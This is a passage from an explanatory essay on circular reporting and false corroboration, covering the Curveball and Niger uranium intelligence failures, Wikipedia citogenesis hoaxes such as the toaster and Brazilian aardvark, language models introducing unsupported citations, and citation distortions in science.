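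The Commission judged that INC sources had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments, and CIA investigators found no link between the INC and Curveball. The INC source mattered because he seemed to confirm Curveball's account. Defense HUMINT has since changed its recall procedure, but it was slow to deal with old cases. In March 2005 it still had not recalled the reports of another INC source, who had described a nuclear facility that the CIA could not locate.

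### The trailers

In April and May 2003 coalition forces in Iraq found two trailers carrying laboratory equipment. American officials sent photographs to Germany, where Curveball said that some components looked like those on the units he had described. According to the Los Angeles Times, he added that he had not worked on these vehicles. In May the CIA said the trailers were probably mobile plants for making biological agents and cited them as evidence that Iraq had been hiding a programme.

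This was a loop of the kind described earlier. Analysts suspected that the trailers were weapons plants because they resembled Curveball's description, and then asked Curveball whether they matched it. His answer could add very little, since a fabricator had good reason to say he recognized the equipment. But the trailers were physical evidence that engineers could examine without relying on him. After such examination, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to generate hydrogen.

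Investigators in Baghdad also vetted Curveball, which nobody had done in 2000. They found that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret project began, and travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. In May the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all his reports.

### The uranium documents

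The Niger story began with three reports that a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the CIA first reported on 15 October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. Its second report, on 5 February 2002, included what was supposedly the "verbatim text" of the agreement. A week later the DIA used that second report as the basis for its own, which said Niger would supply 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore. Neither agency had seen the original contract when it reported the sale.

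Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract. He also said that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999, which he took to mean uranium, and that he had let the subject drop. Wilson's report had an independent source, but readers could treat it as evidence for or against the uranium claim.

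The October 2002 estimate stated that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake". On 9 October, days after its publication, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of papers that included the alleged agreement. The same month, the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that the papers might not be authentic. Part of the CIA also received them but neither kept copies nor sent them to headquarters, and WINPAC did not obtain them for several months.

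Meanwhile, analysts kept repeating the claim. In mid-January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for evidence of a nuclear programme other than some disputed aluminium tubes. WINPAC replied with a paper that cited "fragmentary reporting" on African uranium and left out the doubts about the documents. The National Security Council and the Defense Secretary's office asked similar questions and got answers that also left out the doubts. On 28 January Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Africa. CIA officers had told Powell about the doubts, and he left the claim out of his speech a week later.

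When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) received copies of the Niger documents from the United States, its staff immediately recognized them as forgeries. The letterhead, signatures and official titles were wrong, and one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday. The IAEA's director told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents were forged, and the CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

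The CIA then compared the documents with the reports it had received a year earlier. Errors in the forgeries also appeared in the "verbatim" text in the February 2002 report, so that report must have come from the same papers. In early April the CIA issued a recall notice for the three original reports. Its officers later told the Commission that they had recalled only two and had reissued, with a warning, the third, which contained some other information.

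Even then the DIA told the Defense Secretary's office that other reporting supported the story, meaning Wilson's report and one that uranium destined for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin. A Defense HUMINT officer had already checked the warehouse and seen what appeared to be bales of cotton, but the service did not report this until February 2003.

The British government never withdrew its claim, and Lord Butler's review of British intelligence judged it well founded in July 2004. According to the review, several sources had indicated that Iraqi officials visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium, and the government did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment. The CIA had concluded in June 2003 that, without the forgeries, there was too little reporting to show that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had done so after 1991.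 A senior Iraqi scientist told its investigators that the purpose of the 1999 visit was to invite Niger's president to Baghdad, and they found a record of Iraq turning down an offer of uranium in 2001.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Butler asked whether the British statement was reasonable given the available intelligence, while the Survey Group asked what Iraq had done. It remains unclear to outside readers whether the British sources were independent of the foreign service that had misled the CIA, because Butler's published review did not identify those sources.

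### Circular reporting or false corroboration

The Niger case fits the definition of circular reporting well. The CIA's reports, the DIA's report and the later replies to policymakers were based largely on one set of forged papers, though together they looked like a growing body of evidence. Their influence was limited, however. The estimate's key judgments did not include the uranium claim, and only the Department of Energy relied on it in concluding that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

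Curveball is a less clear case of circular reporting. The estimate relied almost entirely on one man's story but presented it as the product of several sources. However, nobody has shown that the three supporting sources copied him, and as far as anyone knows, their reports had separate origins, all of them unreliable. This is better described as false corroboration. Tracing the Niger reports to their origin would have uncovered the forgeries, but tracing the mobile-factory reports would have led to four apparently separate origins, and only vetting could have shown that they were unreliable.

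One part of the Curveball case was closer to true circular reporting. The December 2002 summary mentioned that several allied services had judged him credible, but they had all assessed the same man's statements. *Case Study* warns of "unwitting circular reporting" when services share intelligence without revealing their sources, and gives such sharing as one reason Western agencies seemed unanimous about Iraq.

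The Commission found the same weakness in routine intelligence reports. An analyst reading a series of CIA reports usually could not tell whether they came from one source or several. (The CIA has since rewritten its source descriptions.) The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the president receives each morning, made this problem worse. The Commission observed that a "daily drumbeat of reports on the same topic" seems like corroboration even when all the reports come from a single source. Readers could unintentionally add to this effect by asking questions, since the answer to one official's question often went out as another article, and other officials then saw more intelligence accumulating on the subject.

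### Prior belief and political pressure

All this explains why weak evidence looked strong to people who saw only the finished assessments, but not why the WINPAC analysts believed Curveball. They knew how much depended on him and had seen many of the warnings about him. The Commission's main explanation is that they had already made up their minds. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to be fooled again. A reasonable suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons became a presumption, and analysts came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. In twelve years they wrote no paper on the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons. If this is right, a better source label would have helped Powell but might not have changed minds at WINPAC.

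Critics of the Bush administration put more weight on political pressure. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that a Senate inquiry into the intelligence had covered "less than half the story", and pointed out that the agencies' reporting shifted dramatically during 2002. Crail, in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, reports the Senate committee's June 2008 finding that the intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's specific claims.

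The Commission found no case in which an analyst changed a judgment because of pressure. Much of its evidence on this point comes from the analysts themselves, and people may adapt to what their superiors want without noticing. The Commission did hear of a "climate" in which war seemed inevitable. One Energy Department analyst denied any pressure, but admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the nuclear claim. According to the Los Angeles Times, a CIA supervisor answered a late warning about Curveball by writing that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said".

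The dates are evidence against pressure as the original cause, at least for biological weapons. The agencies first raised their assessment in 2000, before Bush took office, and WINPAC had dropped its main caveat by October 2001. Pressure during 2002 cannot explain either step. It could still help explain why so few people went back to the early reports once the case for war depended on them, and why the CIA took until May 2004 to withdraw them.

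## Citogenesis: how errors on Wikipedia acquired sources

Tracing the Curveball and Niger claims to their origins took official inquiries with access to secret files. Almost anyone can trace a claim on Wikipedia, because the site keeps dated copies of earlier versions of its articles. Cases of citogenesis are therefore unusually well documented examples of circular reporting.

### The four steps

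Citogenesis starts with an unsourced edit to Wikipedia, which a journalist or author repeats in print. A volunteer editor then cites the printed version as the source. If the statement carried a "citation needed" tag, someone removes it, and later readers see an ordinary sentence with a footnote to a respectable source.

Randall Munroe's xkcd comic of 16 November 2011 uses the invented claim that Steven Chu, then the US energy secretary, designed the scroll lock key for a college project. Surprised readers look the claim up and flag it for review, but a flag is a request for a source, and by then one exists. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, had pointed to a related danger in a 2006 email quoted in the site's verifiability policy. He complained that editors were tagging "I heard it somewhere" information when they should have been removing it. The policy still allows the tag as an interim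 step.

The first two steps can take less than a day. In February 2009, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg was presented as Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to his long list of first names on German Wikipedia. Many major German newspapers printed the extra name the next day, according to the fan wiki that explains xkcd.

### The inventor of the toaster

The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* (2022) recounts that on 6 February 2012 a university lecturer warned a class against using Wikipedia as a source and mentioned that a friend had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex promptly replaced the friend's name with that of the student next to him, Alan MacMasters, and wrote that MacMasters had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. Neither student knew who had invented it.

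The Daily Mirror soon listed MacMasters's toaster among the inventions that "put British genius on the map". In February 2013 Alex gave MacMasters his own article, illustrated with a photograph of Alex edited to look Victorian. Over the years he added increasingly ridiculous details, such as work on the lighting of the London Underground. When the media repeated these details, he cited their reports in the article and, as he put it, "they would become fact". He also said other editors had contributed many of the embellishments, according to Wikipedia's *Alan MacMasters hoax*.

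More than a dozen books and a Scottish government website named MacMasters as the inventor. A primary school held a day of activities in his memory. In 2018 the Bank of England put him on a list of 989 eligible candidates for the next £50 note but dropped him after extra checks.

The hoax ended in July 2022 because a 15-year-old schoolboy thought the photograph looked edited and said so on Reddit. Members of a forum for critics of Wikipedia spread his post, and within 24 hours Wikipedia's editors had nominated the article for deletion. Readers had found no reason for doubt in the footnotes, which matched the article, but they could judge the photograph without relying on those sources.

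Alex intended to deceive, so this was disinformation as well as citogenesis. Unusually, he both wrote the claim and cited the newspapers for it himself.

### The Brazilian aardvark

The coati, a relative of the raccoon, lives in the Americas. Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, had seen some at Iguaçu Falls in Brazil and mistaken them for aardvarks, which are unrelated and live in Africa. In July 2008, as a private joke, he added to Wikipedia's coati article, without a source, that the animal was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. About a year later he searched for the phrase and found it on hundreds of websites.

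On 21 June 2010 three British newspapers reported on exotic animals living wild in the United Kingdom. The Independent gave "Brazilian aardvark" as another name for the coati. The Metro described coatis as "a kind of Brazilian aardvark", and the Daily Express used the nickname as if it were the name of a species, reporting that there were about ten Brazilian aardvark in Cumbria.

Wikipedia's article eventually cited a newspaper story that had repeated the name, making the sourcing circular. Books from the University of Chicago Press and Cambridge University Press also used the name. The Cambridge book used it in a passage on the 18th-century naturalist Buffon's complaint that nearly every naturalist had copied a mistake about the animal's toes from the same predecessor.

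The name stayed on Wikipedia until May 2014, when Eric Randall revealed the joke in The New Yorker and editors removed it. Breves had not planned any of this, and everyone after him, including whoever added the footnote, could have acted in good faith.

### Why the footnote is hard to remove

In January 2014 someone added a false claim to the comedian Dave Gorman's Wikipedia article, saying that he had once taken a break from comedy to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. The Northern Echo, a newspaper in Darlington, repeated the claim in September. Gorman wrote on Twitter that it had never happened, and someone deleted it from the article. A couple of days later it was back, with a footnote to the Northern Echo. Gorman described the episode in a stand-up routine, which an editor transcribed on the talk page of Wikipedia's *List of citogenesis incidents*.

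The footnote shifted the burden of proof. The verifiability policy requires an editor who adds or restores a statement to supply a reliable source that directly supports it. Once an editor has done so in good faith, anyone who wants the statement removed must explain what is wrong with the source. The newspaper article met the requirement even though, as far as anyone can tell, its information about the Pacific Rim came from Wikipedia.

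Editors judge a source's reliability largely by its type. The policy favours peer-reviewed publications, university textbooks, books from respected publishers and reputable newspapers, and it rules out most forum posts and personal websites. The Cambridge book was some of the best evidence for the Brazilian aardvark by these criteria, and the policy even uses Cambridge University Press as its example of a publisher whose name bears on reliability. Judging by type is sensible for volunteers who cannot investigate every claim, since good publishers do check more. But a good reputation shows only how carefully a publisher usually works. By Goldman's test, a newspaper's agreement counts only to the extent that it might have rejected a false claim, and a reporter has little reason to check a harmless detail in a friendly article about a comedian.

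The same habit can keep out a correction. In 2016 Mark Dominus noticed that a mountain on the dwarf planet Ceres was named Ysolo Mons, after an Albanian aubergine festival that someone had apparently invented on Wikipedia in 2012. He reported this, and the US Geological Survey wrote back that it would rename the mountain. When he passed on the news, a Wikipedia editor replied that an email was not a reliable source. Another editor then found the change on the agency's website, with a note that it was made "to correct an error".

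To prevent circular sourcing, the policy also bars editors from citing Wikipedia in any language, websites that mirror it, or publications that rely on material from it, except in statements about Wikipedia itself. If editors find something useful in another Wikipedia article, they must confirm that the article's sources support it and cite those sources directly. Mirrors are often easy to recognize, but the publications that cause citogenesis are much harder to catch because their authors rarely say they used Wikipedia.

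Another rule requires several high-quality sources for any exceptional claim. It would not have stopped the toaster story, because a Scottish engineer was a believable inventor and the claim did not seem exceptional. Having several sources also doesn't help when they all trace back to the same one, as the newspapers and books about the Brazilian aardvark did.

A 2013 op-ed in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, observed that editors quickly remove or tag unreferenced statements but are very unlikely to check a newly added reference, even one they could open online. A hoaxer can therefore cite a book that does not exist, without waiting for a news outlet to repeat the false claim. English Wikipedia also has too few editors for the work. According to the BBC, it has more than 6.5 million articles and fewer than 125,000 regular editors, or over 50 articles per editor.

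### What dated revisions can prove

In 2016 an editor on the talk page proposed a standard of proof for the list of incidents. Each entry should link to three things:

1. the first version of the article that contained the false claim without a citation
2. the publication that then used the claim
3. the version of the article that cited this publication

If the dates run in that order, the publication cannot have been the source of Wikipedia's claim. Few other media allow this check. A news website can change a page without leaving a trace, and readers of the 2002 intelligence estimate could not look up when "cannot confirm" became "has". Recorded dates are also more reliable than people's memories. Inverse's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* dates the toaster prank to 2011, while the BBC links it to a lecture in February 2012. The toaster article's revision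 history can settle which is right.

However, a journalist who repeats a claim after it appears on Wikipedia may have found it in an older book that is not online. One editor who looked into a claim about the actor Roger Moore found a series of pages that repeated it, but could establish only that none of the dated ones was older than the suspected edit of April 2007. Another wrote to a suspicious source's author, who did not remember where the information had come from. The toaster and aardvark cases are more certain because the people who made up the claims have admitted it.

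The list is looser than its title suggests. An editor pointed out in 2020 that a case is citogenesis only if someone cites the copied claim back on Wikipedia. The editor suspected that most of the entries were hoaxes that outsiders had copied from Wikipedia or from each other, without anyone citing those copies on Wikipedia.

One editor used the dates to trace their own mistake. "Crystallogen", as a name for the group of chemical elements that includes carbon and silicon, appeared on French Wikipedia in January 2006, in an article by an anonymous user. Someone translated it for Wikipedia's sister dictionary in June 2012. The editor brought it into English Wikipedia that September and added it to a chart of the elements in February 2013, assuming that printed references existed. Chemistry papers from 2013 to 2015 used the word, as did a book from the scientific publisher Wiley. Apart from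 the French article, the only earlier use the editor could find was in a patent of 2009–2010, which might have drawn on that article.

At first the editor thought it was too late to do anything, because chemists had adopted the word with the meaning Wikipedia had given it. Enough repetition can make a name correct, but not a date or the identity of an inventor. A few days later the editor found that most references still used "crystallogen" in older, unrelated senses, so the editor kept it only as a rare alternative.

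### How long hoaxes last

The best-known measurements cover hoax articles, whole entries on invented subjects. *Disinformation on the Web*, a 2016 paper by Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec, found that editors catch most hoaxes quickly but that about one in a hundred survives for more than a year. The article on MacMasters lasted over nine years.

Kumar and his colleagues also used five months of Wikipedia's server logs to see how far hoaxes had spread. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), a survey Kumar co-wrote, reports that readers had followed links to the average hoax from only 1.1 different places on the web. But 7% of the hoaxes had at least five such links, so this small group accounts for at least 30% of all the links. These figures don't include newspapers that copy a hoax without linking to it, which is the kind of reuse citogenesis depends on.

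Studies of this kind can include only hoaxes that someone has found. *Hoaxpedia* (2024), a collection of hoax articles for training detection software, has the same limit. Undiscovered hoaxes have all lasted until now, so the true share of long-lived hoaxes is probably higher than one in a hundred, though nobody can say by how much. Inverse likewise calls the prevalence of citogenesis practically impossible to know.

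The figures also leave out small edits to genuine articles. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) separates hoaxes, which create new articles, from vandalism, which damages existing ones, and calls vandalism by far the larger problem. MacMasters began as a changed name in the toaster article, and the Brazilian aardvark was only a phrase. A false phrase in a sound article may well be harder to notice than a false article, but the hoax studies cannot show whether it is.

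### Language models as authors and readers

With a language model, an error can acquire a source without a newspaper repeating it first. *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited* (Polygnotus, 2026) describes chatbot-written passages on Wikipedia that arrive with references already attached. The chloroplast paper was cited in a list of Chicago's tallest buildings, and an article about a fish cited a 1975 paper on the drug lorazepam and sexual disorders. Polygnotus argues that chatbots have learned what an encyclopedia article looks like, including the numbers that identify papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, without learning what the numbers are for. Those numbers start at 1, so an invented one can easily belong to a real paper. An editor who only checks that the source exists will miss the problem, because finding it requires comparing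 the paper with the sentence that cites it.

Translation can add similar errors to articles that were sound in the original. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that an editor, Ilyas Lebleu, spot-checked the first few of a batch of translations made largely by language models. Some swapped sources or added sentences without explanation. A draft on a French noble family cited a book page that did not mention the family.

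These cases produce the same result as the fourth step, a statement with a footnote that does not support it, but they do so at once, without the loop in which a claim leaves Wikipedia and comes back. Wikipedia's editors have responded with a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch, which took effect on 24 November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The problem still appeared modest in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026), which estimated the influence of language models at about 1% in certain categories of articles. That figure covers influence of any kind, so it gives little indication of how many errors the models introduced. The paper also warns that systems that look things up before answering could become less reliable if the text they consult is contaminated.

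Language models also repeat false claims they find. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* discusses a researcher who invented an eye condition called bixonimania to test whether chatbots would treat it as real, which they did. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* gives answers from April 2024, in which Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of the answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids, so a person who had never heard of the disease could learn of it from a chatbot.

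These answers take the claim halfway round a loop. The loop would be complete if someone published the chatbots' information as fact and a chatbot or reference work then cited that publication as evidence for the disease. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, but that page doesn't complete the loop because it is about a famous fake, like Wikipedia's current article on the MacMasters hoax.

A language model wrote Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI published in October 2025. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that the Guardian tested ChatGPT and found it citing Grokipedia in some answers. According to Dataconomy, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, but not on those where Grokipedia's errors had been widely reported, such as the HIV/AIDS epidemic. One answer repeated claims about the historian Richard Evans that the Guardian had already debunked.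 Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia. OpenAI replied that it aims to draw on "a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints".

A false entry is likely to do the most harm on obscure subjects, because few other pages exist to contradict it. The Guardian's test showed that claims pass from Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, into chatbots' answers, but not that Grokipedia then uses such answers as sources, so circular sourcing was not demonstrated here either.

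The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which does not name a real technique, has come closer to completing the loop. In April 2025 the AI Incident Database recorded that researchers had traced it from scientific papers back to contaminated training data. Models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could reproduce it. If developers train later models on the papers that contain it, the phrase will have returned to training data with the added authority of scientific publication. That loop would still consist only of copied text, whereas citogenesis also requires somebody to cite one of those papers as proof that the technique exists.

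Closed loops through chatbots may be more common than these cases suggest, because they would be hard to prove. The standard proposed for Wikipedia's list depends on a public, dated record of the unsourced claim. A chatbot's answer normally goes to one person, and the same question may get a different answer the next day. If a journalist took the name of the toaster's inventor from a chatbot, an editor who later doubted the article would have no revision to compare it with.

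## Citation chains in science

Claims are easier to trace through scientific papers than through chatbots. Papers are public and dated, and they list the works they rely on, so a patient reader can follow a claim back until the citations reach an experiment or end without one. Citation chains are normal because nobody can repeat every experiment they mention. They do no harm as long as the original source is sound and every author reports it accurately.

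A reference can mislead in three ways, and each calls for a different check. The claim may be false even when people cite it accurately, as with the pages that repeated Veramoor's founding date. A reader can discover this only by checking the original evidence. A citing author may also misreport a sound source, for instance by turning "perhaps 1204" into "1204", which a reader can discover by comparing the two texts. Or the source may not exist, which a reader can usually discover by searching a library catalogue.

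### Beta amyloid in a muscle disease

Sporadic inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. Many specialists came to believe that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, investigated how this belief had spread but did no experiments to test it.

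Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the medical database PubMed and found 766 papers that might discuss beta amyloid or two closely related molecules in muscle disease. Of these, 242 contained statements about whether the molecules were abnormally present in patients' muscle. He recorded each statement and the references cited for it, 675 in all, and classed each reference as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked his work for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data. Greenberg then drew a network with each paper as a point and each citation as a link. It covered everything in the database up to October 2007.

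Four of the papers reported finding the molecules in patients' muscle. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers reported data that weakened or refuted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

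Of the ten papers' 214 citations, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*, the systematic neglect of papers whose content conflicts with a claim. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the bias. One of these two reported that immune cells invading the muscle produced beta amyloid in all inflammatory muscle diseases, which suggested another origin for the protein. Its authors cited other papers with data on beta amyloid 104 times but never cited this one.

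*Amplification* is the growth of support through citations to papers that contain no data on the claim. Greenberg measured it by counting paths, which are chains of successive citations. If ten papers cite a review that cites four data papers, those fourteen citations create forty paths from the ten papers to the data. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations rose sevenfold to 636, while the number of supportive paths rose 777-fold to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of all paths, compared with 8% for four other papers chosen at random.

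These path counts show how often a reader following references would meet the claim, but they do not measure evidence, since the reviews added no data. Greenberg also ranked the papers by a method that search engines use to find authoritative web pages. All of the top ten supported the claim, but only four had tested it. When he simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical work available at the time, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. This result was nearly inevitable, because extra citations raise a paper's rank, but it suggests that those papers had been obscure mainly because they were neglected.

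### How a hypothesis became a fact

Greenberg's third distortion is *invention*, in which citations create support that the cited papers do not contain. He describes several forms.

| Form of invention | What the citing author does | Example from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversion | Cites a paper but changes its meaning | Authors of three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, though it had found nothing in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two |
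| Citation transmutation | Turns a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | Authors stated as fact that beta amyloid appears before other damage |
| Dead end citation | Cites a paper with nothing on the subject | 9 of 37 citations about when beta amyloid appears |
| Back door invention | Presents abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts, in seven papers |

He also found titles that announced experimental results the papers did not report. Over ten years, the three diverted citations in the first row grew into 7,848 supportive paths because later authors cited the papers that contained them.

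The transmutation concerned timing. If beta amyloid causes the disease, it should appear before the other damage. In one of the four supportive papers, the researchers had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes". A 2006 paper stated as fact that such deposits come before the holes that form in diseased muscle fibres and cited the earlier paper as proof, so the suggestion became a finding through citation alone. The wording became more certain, much as it had in the intelligence reports on Iraq, but here anyone with access to a medical library could have compared the two sentences.

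To see whether the claim had reached grant applications, Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 successful proposals under the Freedom of Information Act and received nine. Eight contained citation bias or invention. They cited papers with original data 23 times, and only one of those citations was to content critical of the claim. In one proposal, the applicants justified their focus on beta amyloid by stating that its precursor accumulates early in the disease, and they cited two papers. One presented the statement only as a hypothesis. The other called it likely and cited the first paper as support, so the two references a reviewer would have seen both led back to one hypothesis.

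Greenberg thinks many authors didn't know about the critical data because no review article mentioned those data. Researchers also have little reason to keep writing about something they failed to find, so discussion of negative results tends to fade. Funding agencies want a strong hypothesis based on the current literature, which rewards applicants for repeating what it already favours. None of these causes requires dishonesty. However, Greenberg's study covers only one claim, so it cannot show how common such networks are, and it depends partly on his own reading of what other authors meant.

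### Five sentences about addiction

In 1980 the New England Journal of Medicine published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received narcotics, and found four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction "is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review. They had no data on people who take opioids at home for months or years.

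In 2017 Leung, Juurlink and colleagues published a study of the 608 citations the letter had received up to the end of March that year. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing author had portrayed the letter. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72% used it as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Citations had risen sharply after the long-acting painkiller OxyContin came onto the market in the mid-1990s. One citing author, quoted by CBS News, wrote that one group of pain patients was "literally at no risk for addiction".

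The letter was a sound source that later papers misreported. Porter and Jick may well have counted correctly, and they limited their conclusion to the kind of patient they had studied. Later papers left out that limit, so a reader who accepted the letter's figures could still draw a dangerous conclusion from a paper that cited it. Inverse made the same mistake even while reporting on the 2017 count. It summarized the letter as reporting that patients with chronic pain are very unlikely to become addicted, although Porter and Jick had not studied such patients.

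The count doesn't show who copied from whom. Some authors may have read the letter and overstated its findings, while others may have copied both the reference and the misreading from an earlier paper. The letter's effect on prescribing is also uncertain. According to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, Juurlink and his co-authors believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis* (Becker and Fiellin, 2017) argues that the letter alone is unlikely to have had a profound effect on care, and treats its misuse as typical of how drug companies and others influenced doctors. The journal has since attached a note warning that authors have cited the letter "heavily and uncritically".

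Misreporting on this scale is exceptional, but milder cases are common. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, describes how Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology. The cited article did not support the claim at all in 7.2% of cases and was open to a different interpretation in 11.1%.

### The decimal point in the spinach story

In 1995 K. Sune Larsson published an article in the Journal of Internal Medicine about how inadequate citation spreads false data. One of his examples was the belief that spinach is rich in iron. He wrote that a misplaced decimal point in a publication from the 1930s had made the iron content look ten times too high, citing a 1981 article by T. J. Hamblin in the British Medical Journal.

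Ole Bjørn Rekdal looked up Hamblin's article for his own paper, *Academic urban legends* (2014), and describes the search in the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016). He found that Larsson had made several errors in reporting what Hamblin wrote. Hamblin gave no reference for the decimal point error and no names or dates that would let anyone check it. Other journal articles and books repeated the story with references that led back to Hamblin's one sentence. Some gave no reference, including a guide to writing scientific papers.

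In 2010, the criminologist Mike Sutton searched for the original mistake said to have given spinach its reputation for being rich in iron. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), he found neither a faulty measurement nor a later correction, and different versions of the story named different German chemists. Spinach is an unremarkable source of iron, so people who repeated the story were right about that, but their explanation of why anyone had thought otherwise was unsupported.

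Rekdal considers three ways an author who finds the story in Larsson's article could cite it. Citing Larsson alone hides that he got it from someone else. Writing "Hamblin, cited in Larsson" is honest and shows the whole chain. Citing Hamblin without having read him is, in Rekdal's view, an academic lie, and it is usually impossible to detect. It is also the most effective way to launder the claim, because it removes Larsson from the chain and makes the author appear to have read the original.

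Rekdal found a similar irony in how people have quoted a remark by Katherine Frost Bruner, a former editorial assistant at the American Psychological Association. She wrote that an inaccurate reference would stand in print as "a monument to the writer's carelessness". According to The Scholarly Kitchen, most people who have quoted her on accuracy have misquoted her.

Citogenesis is a special case of the *Woozle effect*, an older name for findings gaining authority through repeated citation rather than new evidence. Researchers on family violence were using the name by about 1980. It comes from A. A. Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh* (1926), in which Pooh and Piglet walk round a clump of trees following the tracks of an animal they call a Woozle. After each lap they find more tracks and conclude that more animals have joined it, until Pooh realizes that the footprints are their own.

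A recent Woozle concerns how much of the planet lichens cover. *Scientific telephone* (Drotos, Larson and McMullin, 2024) traced a popular estimate to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for it. The estimate appeared 37 times in popular media and in 76 academic articles, which had themselves been cited 4,125 times in total. Some authors had changed the number or its context.

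People may keep repeating a myth after a paper debunks it, just as they keep citing papers after retraction. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers debunking scientific myths. Of these articles, 468 (76%) affirmed the myth and only 40 (7%) opposed it. A citation count would not distinguish between the two groups.

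### What copied misprints reveal

*Read before you cite!*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, estimates that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it. The estimate is based on identical mistakes in reference lists, which may be a sign that authors cited works they had not read. The main example is a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

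Their first estimate is simple. Of the 196 authors with a misprint, 151 repeated a mistake that someone else had already made, so they must have copied the reference. The other 45 get the benefit of the doubt and count as readers. If D is the number of distinct misprints and T the total, the share of readers R is at most about

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

To extend this to all citers, they modelled how misprints spread. Each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper, chosen at random. With probability R the author goes to the original, and otherwise the author copies the reference as it stands. Either way there is a small probability M of a new misprint. In the long run, the share of references that are wrong, t, satisfies

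t = M + (1 − R)(1 − M)t.

The first term covers new misprints, and the second covers authors who copy an existing misprint without adding one of their own. M is 45/4,300, or about 0.0105, and t is 196/4,300, or about 0.0456, which gives R ≈ 0.22. Accounting for the time misprints take to accumulate lowers the estimate to 0.17.

The argument depends on identical misprints being unlikely to occur by chance. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the number of ways to misprint one digit of a four-digit page number at 10,000, but there are only 36, since each of the four digits can change to nine others. Some small clusters of identical misprints could therefore be coincidences, and counting those authors as copiers makes R too low. A chain of copying still explains the 78 identical mistakes more easily than chance does, because 196 misprints spread evenly over 36 possibilities would give only five or six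 of each.

A more serious objection is that copying a reference does not prove that someone didn't read the paper. A researcher may read an article carefully and later copy the reference from a colleague's list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as writing one from the original, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the error. They also define a reader generously, as anyone who consulted the original or another trusted source when compiling the reference.

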